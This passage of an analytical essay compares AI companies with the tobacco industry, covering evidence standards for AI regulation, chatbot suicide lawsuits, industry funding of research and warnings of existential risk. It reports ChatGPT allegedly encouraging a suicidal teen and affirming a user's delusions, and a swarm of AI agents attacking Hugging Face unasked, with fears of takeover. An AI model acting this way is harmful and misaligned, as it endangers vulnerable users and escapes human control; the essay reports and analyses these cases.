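Lawsuits can give companies another reason not to look for risks. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could later sway a jury against them. A company that follows such advice will write less down, and perhaps investigate less. A lawyer at Brown & Williamson recommended much the same thing in 1986. A legal duty to document risks would remove the advantage companies gain by not looking for them.

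This is a good argument for distrusting a lack of evidence, but it can't show how large the unmeasured harms are. Some of the missing evidence might well be reassuring.

Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Lofgren's group, commenting on SB 1047, complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". Fred Singer, arguing against action on climate change in 1990, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

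The quotations are hard to tell apart, but whether the doctor's was reasonable in 1965, or Lofgren's in 2024, depends on the evidence at the time rather than the wording. The doctor's sentence would have been quite reasonable in 1940, but by 1965 the Surgeon General's committee had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men.

### Why ignorance might favour some rules

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which covers how developers work and what they must document or report. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a required nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues do not conclude that governments should ban whatever governments fear.

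They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because registration and reporting are how a government would find out which systems are dangerous. They list fifteen such measures, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had only one in place in February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

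Rules of this kind often apply only to models whose training exceeds a set cost or amount of computing power. Critics of these thresholds point out that cost is a poor measure of danger. Casper and colleagues reply that if the rule only requires registration, the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible".

If two rules prevent the same amount of harm, the cheaper one is justified at a lower probability of harm. Suppose a harm would cost H and has probability p, and a rule costing C would prevent a share s of it. The rule is worth having if p × s × H > C, or p > C/(s × H). For a hypothetical harm of $10 billion, a ban that costs $1 billion and prevents half the harm is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20%. A registration rule that costs $5 million and eventually prevents just as much is worthwhile if the probability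 is above 0.1%.

But registering a dangerous model doesn't make it safe. If the information rarely changed anyone's decisions and prevented only 1% of the harm, the required probability would be 5%. So process rules can be justified on weaker evidence, as Casper and colleagues say, but only if somebody uses what companies report.

Most of SB 1047 regulated process, but its limit on releasing dangerous models was substantive. The lack of past mass casualties was a relevant objection to that limit, because the limit might have forced a developer to withhold a useful model over a danger nobody had observed. The objection was much weaker against requiring developers to write down how they would test for the danger. Lofgren's group also worried about the bill's effects on American competitiveness, and better evidence on risk would not have settled that concern.

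Companies might also fear that what they report will lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits. Casper and colleagues agree that it might, but only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is supposed to do. Their answer is convincing if policymakers interpret the reports correctly, but an alarming test result can be easy to misunderstand.

### The case for asking for more

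Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on numbers that nobody can check. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call it "not meaningful" to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future AI that would match or surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Casper and colleagues quote their reason: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of earlier houses. An astronomer has no record of asteroids destroying cities but can calculate an asteroid's orbit from well-tested physics. A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has neither a record of similar events nor an accepted theory, and no one can show that another forecaster who says 0.1% is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the precautionary principle, the idea that a possible harm can be serious enough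 to justify action before there is proof. They want policymakers to avoid committing to policies that depend on such estimates.

But if no estimate is meaningful, nobody can say the risk is low enough to ignore. The argument also doesn't apply to harms that have already happened, since researchers can count those. Helberg called rules against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem", but researchers can measure discrimination now, and an international expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio lists bias among the risks with clear evidence of harm.

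Mistaken rules can keep useful products off the market, and large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. Bengio's panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence could leave society unprepared or make a harm impossible to prevent. Hill's lecture dealt with the same trade-off in medicine.

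Casado asked for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds to the risks that exist without it. This is a sensible request, and Doll and Hill made a similar comparison between smokers and non-smokers. But nobody can make that comparison for a model that does not exist yet. As Casper and colleagues note, any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculative, so a government that waited until it fully understood that risk would always be regulating the previous generation of models.

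A standard of evidence is not wrong because cigarette companies abused it. They told the public, correctly, that a statistical association need not be causal. Fisher's question about whether a hidden common cause explained both smoking and lung cancer was also legitimate, and Cornfield's group answered it with a calculation. If the question had been dismissed as an industry talking point, smokers would have had no reason to believe the answer.

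A fairer test is to ask what evidence would satisfy the person demanding it. Fisher named some, but the signatories of the Frank Statement did not. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Bommasani and sixteen others, falls somewhere in between. It sets out four milestones: a classification of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues call these "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them, and argue that existing work might already count.

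They also object that five of the seventeen had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta. The others had co-founded companies that future rules might affect, including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the companies.

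Readers were entitled to that information, and the criticism is justified. But it doesn't show that the five wanted delay, and their argument should still be judged on its merits. The article applied its high standard only to highly committal policy, which is close to the distinction Casper and colleagues make. It also called for incident reporting and a registry, although it did not say what regulators should do about them. The later actions of some of the five are better evidence of their intentions.

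### The California report's use of tobacco

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other academics to advise on how California should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which their working group published in June 2025, used tobacco as one of its historical cases. Five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article helped to lead, write or advise on the report. Two of them, Li and Percy Liang, were among those Casper and colleagues had criticised for undisclosed ties.

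In the report's account, the tobacco companies knew more about their product than anyone else, and they drowned out independent research when legislators might have acted. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones, and the weak federal rule then overrode tougher state efforts.

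Bommasani and colleagues draw two lessons from this. The first is that policymakers should require frontier AI companies to publish more information about their models, because the companies have the fullest information. The second is that outsiders need to be able to verify a company's claims, because it can distort what it publishes. They say explicitly that they are not suggesting AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies, and note that many AI companies have called for transparency.

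The report also rejects the idea that only harm that has already occurred counts as evidence. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. Models, simulations, historical cases and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave can all count. This differs considerably from the objection in Lofgren's letter, although the report takes no position on any particular bill.

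Within eight months of the veto, there was also more evidence of the kind Newsom had asked for, some of it from the companies' own voluntary reports. In February 2025 Anthropic said there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. By May it had added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These findings concerned what models might enable, and no mass casualties had followed.

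Both groups therefore want governments to collect evidence before they have proof of catastrophe, and both recommend whistleblower protection, outside assessment and incident reports. They differ more over what to do meanwhile. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to "center their calculus" on marginal risk, while Casper and colleagues worry that vague requests to understand marginal risk better will become an excuse for doing nothing. Casado had gone further than either group by asking that marginal risk be better understood before any new AI rules are made, and on this point the tobacco comparison fits him better than it fits the academics.

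### Causation in the chatbot lawsuits

Asking for proof of causation is normal in a lawsuit, because the person suing usually has the burden of proof. American courts often distinguish general causation, which is whether a product can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it did so in one person's case. Cigarette companies contested both.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in their son's messages, and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

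OpenAI replied in a court filing in November that a full reading of the chats showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Carrier Management, 2025). It also attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product (quoted in TechSpot). OpenAI's terms forbade asking for advice on self-harm and, according to Gizmodo, required minors to have a parent's permission.

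OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had used selective portions of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only some sealed.

Earlier suicidal thoughts don't show that the chatbot made no difference. Someone already at risk may be more easily harmed, just as a smoker who has worked with asbestos can still get lung cancer partly from cigarettes. But OpenAI's point is more serious than its tobacco equivalent. Fisher's suggestion that early cancer might incline people to smoke was far-fetched, whereas distress could quite plausibly lead people to turn to a chatbot, so we would expect a link between heavy use and suicide even if chatbots were harmless.

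Plaintiffs in some other cases have tried to meet this objection. Fortune (2025) reported seven suits claiming that ChatGPT had driven people with no earlier mental health problems to suicide or harmful delusions. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers for Lines's family instead claim that the chatbot deepened an illness it had not started. Lines was already in a manic episode and believed he was Jesus Christ. When he told ChatGPT he was afraid that this was a delusion, they allege, it answered that "doubt is part of the journey".

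Smokers could not identify which cigarette started a tumour, but these plaintiffs have a dated record of what the chatbot wrote and how the user responded. Even a complete transcript, however, cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and the Raine family opposed it. The order did not decide whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone. In the memorandum asking for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers blamed design features such as a memory for intimate details, imitation of human empathy and a tendency to agree with the user. They also asserted general causation, writing that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". To show how often that happens,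 someone would need to compare users with similar people who do not use chatbots, as Doll and Hill did with smokers.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, used a free speech defence instead. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment bars such claims over "allegedly harmful speech". The Daily Journal reports that the company's lawyers compared the suit to failed ones over songs, films and video games. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case and said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage.

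This defence could succeed even if the chatbot had contributed to the death, so Character.AI did not need to cast doubt on causation. The company did not concede causation either, because a judge considering such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), and no jury heard the evidence.

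OpenAI has also argued that it could not have known what a gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A woman had sued the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman.

| Defence | Cigarette companies | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| The product does not cause the harm | They called the link with lung cancer unproven for over forty years. | OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. |
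| Something else was to blame | Their lawyers funded research on genes, stress and diet. | OpenAI pointed to Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. |
| The user was responsible | They argued that smokers had known the risk. | OpenAI pointed to breaches of its terms of use. |
| The law protects speech | They relied on protection for statements to Congress. | Character.AI claimed protection for what its chatbot wrote. |

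The resemblance is closest in the second and third rows, but almost any company accused of injuring someone would make those arguments. OpenAI's denial in the Raine case is about one person, while the cigarette companies made a denial that covered every smoker and set up research bodies to support it. They also could not blame misuse, since cigarettes kill people who smoke them as intended.

### The suits by state attorneys general

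On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged that ChatGPT was a dangerous product that had contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and sought to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compared the growing number of cases with the states' suits against cigarette companies in the 1990s.

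Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They cite the age ratings OpenAI gave its app and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They say its products encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide.

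A state that sues over misleading claims usually does not have to prove that the claims injured a particular person. Mississippi avoided a similar difficulty in 1994 by suing the cigarette companies for its own medical costs. OpenAI can therefore win an argument about what caused one user's death and still lose to a state over what it told parents. OpenAI has responded that it built protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

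These suits come closer to the tobacco case than the injury claims do, because they concern the difference between what a company told the public and what it had reason to believe. The states allege that whistleblowers and others inside OpenAI gave the company reason to know of the dangers. Even if a court agrees, that would be weaker evidence than Yeaman's memo, in which he admitted that nicotine was addictive.

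## The view that company money distorts research on AI

Judges and legislators need research on what AI does to people. Technology companies pay for much of that research and hold most of the data. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first circulated in 2020 and published in 2021, compares this situation with the tobacco industry's funding of science. It was written by Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla, of Harvard Medical School. The title alludes to the Whitecoat Project, in which Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no earlier links to tobacco who might testify for the industry.

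### The Grey Hoodie comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla identify four things that tobacco companies gained by funding universities, and look for a counterpart to each among large technology companies.

| What the companies gain | Tobacco | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible public image | Lawyers showed jurors a list of universities that had received the industry's research grants. | Google, Facebook and others founded the Partnership on AI, in which some non-profit members said they had no power. |
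| Influence over universities and events | Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a Toronto law conference after students helped bring charges over a sale to a minor. | Current or recent company staff helped organise nearly every ethics workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from 2015 to 2019. |
| Influence over what scientists study | The industry's council paid for basic cancer research instead of research on smoking. | Companies give grants to academics who study the ethics of AI. |
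| Friendly academics | Lawyers looked for scientists who could testify. | Eric Schmidt of Google cited a paper to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. |

Some of these comparisons are closer than others. Abdalla and Abdalla also liken the Frank Statement to Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress about the misuse of Facebook. But Zuckerberg admitted that the company "didn't do enough" to prevent harm, and the cigarette companies made no such admission.

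"The Grey Hoodie Project" argues that company money can distort research whatever anyone intends. An academic who needs a grant will tend to propose something the company might like, and someone who spends years around a company may come to share its idea of what counts as an ethical problem. Google used similar reasoning in 2017, when it questioned a critical group's work because a rival, Oracle, funded the group. The paper does not claim that technology companies set out to distort research, because it cannot prove it. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but no comparable documents existed for technology companies.

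Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose the comparison with tobacco partly for the reaction it provokes. Early readers had been defensive and thought peer review was enough protection, although medical journals had peer review too. The two researchers also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that the harm these companies do is harder to point to than a death from smoking.

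### The survey of computer science faculty

People often quote two figures from the paper, 88% and 97%, without saying what they are percentages of. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for any financial tie, at any point in their careers, to one of fourteen companies. Grants, doctoral fellowships, consulting jobs and internships all counted.

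| Group | Tie found | No tie | Unknown | Ties as a share of known cases | Ties as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| Those working on AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
| Those with at least one paper on AI ethics | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

The unknown cases are people with too little information online. Academics usually like to list grants and awards, so ties may be less common in this group, but nobody knows. The breakdown by university given with the 88% doesn't add up to the total, apparently because the rows for Stanford and Berkeley repeat those for ethics researchers. The total is probably right, since it matches the number of AI faculty given elsewhere in the paper.

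The gap between 88% and 97% amounts to about three people. If the 33 ethics researchers had ties as often as other AI faculty, about 29 of them would have had one, and the survey found 32. The share of professors who received grants or awards themselves was 58% in both groups (48 of 83 and 19 of 33). Ties to technology companies were very common in the four elite departments surveyed, but there is little sign that companies had singled out ethics researchers.

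### Who controls the evidence

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman, Cailin O'Connor, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, explains how companies can influence research. Tobacco companies used several of the same methods, including burying internal findings and industrial selection, which means funding researchers whose methods already tend to produce results that suit the industry. But tobacco companies did not control the evidence that outsiders needed. Doll and Hill could survey doctors and count the deaths without a cigarette company's permission. A social media company holds most of the records of what people see and do on its platform, and it decides who may use them.

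Throughout the mid-2010s, most social media platforms gave researchers extensive access to data through APIs, which let one program request data from another. The companies cut back this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. X, formerly Twitter, later told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

Researchers who do get access have to trust what the company gives them. In the Social Science One programme, academics waited almost two years for data from Facebook. Several papers had come out before anyone discovered that the data left out nearly half of the users. There is no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers had no other data to check against. In a later project on the 2020 US election, Meta, Facebook's owner, had to approve every experiment. During the study period it also took 63 temporary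 measures against harmful content, which readers of the published papers did not know about. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

Companies can also influence results through study design. In the election project, people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. A result at least that large would arise by chance 1.5% of the time, but the researchers had tested many outcomes, and after they corrected for this the result was no longer statistically significant. Meta's own researchers had used looser standards when they reported benefits of the platform, such as higher turnout. The correction was good practice, but critics object that companies can apply a strict standard to harms and a lenient one to benefits.

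In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) list what only AI developers can see: logs of conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results. They think companies have understandable reasons for keeping this private, because the logs could reveal bias or manipulation and lead to lawsuits. They propose giving academics limited samples, giving accredited auditors more, and letting regulators demand the rest. Chesterman and Loy (2026) write in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities also find the models themselves increasingly hard to examine or reproduce.

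Outsiders are better placed to study some AI risks than others. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test whether it will explain how to make a weapon. Finding out what months of conversation do to a lonely teenager is much harder without the company's records. Researchers could still question users directly, as Doll and Hill did, but this is expensive. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics. One had lost a grant and had to drop a planned study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. Academics without data or money from companies therefore have a practical reason to study models rather than their users.

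### Undisclosed ties in social media research

The most careful count of industry ties so far concerns social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals for disclosable ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. A disclosable tie is funding from, employment by or collaboration with a company that is recent enough that the journal requires authors to declare it. The journals' cutoffs ranged from three to five years.

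They found that 49% of the articles had at least one author with such a tie. A reader who checked the affiliations and acknowledgements could have identified a link to industry in only 20% of the articles. An explicit declaration of no competing interests appeared in 227 articles, and 42% of these had disclosable ties. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* attributes this kind of omission to habit rather than concealment, since many researchers seem to regard their ties as irrelevant.

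The true share is probably higher than 49%. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked their method against the CVs of journal editors, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. The share of authors with ties was lower, at 21% of 1,210, because one tied author is enough for an article to count and there were about four authors per article. If ties were spread at random, about 61% of four-author articles would have at least one tied author (1 − 0.79⁴). But ties were concentrated, with the top 10% of authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

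Editors and reviewers had ties too. Of the 80 academics who had edited articles in the sample, 34% had at least one tie, and none of the published articles mentioned those ties. Among the 82 reviewers who had agreed to publish their names, about 30% did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate from these figures that four in five articles had an author, editor or reviewer with ties. This estimate is less certain than the 49%, because they assumed that anonymous reviewers have ties about as often as those who gave their names.

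The articles covered five topics. Ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users, much as distraction research pointed to causes other than cigarettes. But ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, where companies arguably have as much to fear. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether company money changed what researchers studied or went to researchers already studying those topics.

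### Figures for AI research

The closest figures for AI safety come from Strauss and colleagues, who compared papers by five AI companies with papers by six American universities but did not look for company ties among the academics. Their sample of generative AI research from January 2020 to March 2025 included 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety, compared with 12% for the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

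The companies published less on several risks that arise once people use a product. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to these risks. The rates below are their counts divided by each group's total number of papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
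| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |

Companies wrote relatively little about misinformation and medicine, but twice as much as universities about their models' factual and coding errors. They have a commercial reason to fix such errors, but by writing about them they also admitted that the errors exist. Hardly anyone in either group studied persuasion or addiction, and Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots. The sample leaves out system cards, the documents in which companies report safety tests of a new model, so it understates how much companies publish about risk.

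Citations are a measure of whose research gets attention. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 10% acknowledged company funding. These had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding.

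Their other results are weaker than the title suggests. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups, but the threshold differs between groups. It is 570 citations for the 12% and 893 for the 4%. They also say that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation between the two. The share explained is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%. Company-funded papers did cite one another slightly more than other papers cited them, but the other two groups favoured their own papers even more. Researchers also cite the papers that introduced popular company tools, such as Meta's PyTorch software for building AI models, whatever they think of the company.

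### Companies' control over their own scientists

A company has far more power over its employees, who usually need its permission to publish. In 2020 Google introduced a review of "sensitive topics", which required its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that in at least three cases Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light. The reporters, Dave and Dastin, wrote that a senior manager told the researchers behind a paper on systems that recommend content, like the one YouTube uses, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". An extract posted by a blogger, Hasnain, shows that a draft raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation, and that the published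 version was worded differently. Google declined to comment.

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team, left the company that December. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* says that Google fired her for refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models. TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* calls it an alleged firing. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that after a second prominent researcher also left, Google's research executives told staff they would change the review process.

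The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made publishing harder again. Fortune (2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* cites three former researchers who said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. Protecting an invention is ordinary business, while hiding a product's weaknesses is closer to what Philip Morris did with its laboratory in Germany. DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, as Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes, so protecting its own products can't have been the only reason.

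Former OpenAI staff have made similar complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, left in October 2024 and said it had become hard to publish on every topic he thought important, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Tom Cunningham, who worked on the economics team, left in September 2025 and wrote in a parting message that the team was in effect becoming the company's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes OpenAI's reply that it had only widened the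 team's scope.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The researchers said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*), which could be true even if they did break the rules.

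Much of this evidence comes from people who left unhappy or spoke anonymously, and they may have had other grievances. The Google case is stronger because Reuters had internal correspondence. The case also shows a company trying to change how researchers described their findings, which counts of grants or co-authors cannot show.

### Whether funding changes conclusions

A tie to a company does not necessarily make a researcher biased. Mohamed Abdalla had once been an intern at Google, which would have counted as a tie in his own survey. West had been part of a project with a $50,000 grant from Meta, though he received none of the money, and his and Bergstrom's research centre has had funding from Microsoft. All three went on to criticise the industry. Ties may also result from academic success rather than cause it, because companies want to work with successful academics. In the social media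 study, researchers with six or more articles in the sample almost always had a tie, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not say whether the ties or the publications came first.

There is also a good case for keeping industry involved, because it employs many of the best researchers and some experiments are possible only on its systems. Bo and colleagues' interviewees worried about the neutrality of company research, but one thought companies doing risky research should become more like academics rather than leave that research to them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* rejects a complete separation and asks for disclosure, independent ethical review and better access to data. Abdalla and Abdalla go further. They would accept company money for work on technical problems but want people who study a technology's effects on society to be financially independent of the companies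 that make it.

The strongest reason to doubt the tobacco comparison is that AI companies often publish evidence of danger. In Barnes and Bero's sample, nearly all the reviews of passive smoking by authors with tobacco ties found no harm. Anthropic, by contrast, has reported that people used its Claude models to commit recruitment fraud, write malware and run fake accounts for political campaigns. Strauss and colleagues reply that company disclosures are almost entirely about malicious users and ignore harm from the companies' own pursuit of profit. That criticism of the disclosures is fair, but it doesn't apply to all of the research. Anthropic has also published work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which is a fault in the product itself.

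These studies measure researchers' ties to companies, their topics and their citations. None compares what researchers with and without such ties concluded about the same question. A funding effect on conclusions about AI is therefore still unproven, although other researchers have found one in studies of tobacco, medical products and soft drinks. It would be surprising if AI research were entirely exempt. The size of any effect is unknown, and even its direction is uncertain, because a company may welcome a finding that its model is dangerously capable.

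Researchers could test for the effect by choosing a narrow question where the companies clearly prefer one answer, such as whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. Barnes and Bero did this for passive smoking, and most of the reviews they compared were by authors without tobacco ties. Finding enough independent researchers would be harder in AI. Among the ethics researchers whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could establish, only one had no industry tie.

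## The view that AI companies exaggerate danger instead of denying it

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Manufactured doubt requires a company to deny a harm in public, so the comparison with tobacco seems to fail for this danger. Some critics accept that but argue that AI companies profit from alarming the public, much as cigarette companies profited from reassuring it.

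### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

The 2023 statement contained no specific demands on its signatories. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, had published a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Elon Musk signed that letter, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not.

Amodei's warnings became more urgent in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a 38-page essay in which he warned in January of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had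 sped up sharply since about the summer. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training models, and he wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

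OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not.

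### Distraction, advertising and capture

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which follows automated decision-making in Europe, starts from the Plaza Hotel meeting in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). He argues that the cigarette executives asked for more evidence of a present harm, whereas AI executives draw attention to a future one. A few years ago, governments used "AI risks" to mean documented problems such as discrimination, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In his account, talk of extinction made the documented problems seem small and suggested that only the makers of such powerful systems could control them.

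Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the words of the extinction statement, and seconds later praised the "voluntary rules" that companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril says she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act a few months later. He also doubts the motives behind the pause letter, since none of the executives who signed it paused.

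This argument does not require a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. The argument also does not require anyone to lie, just as the tobacco committee did not need to lie to support asbestos research.

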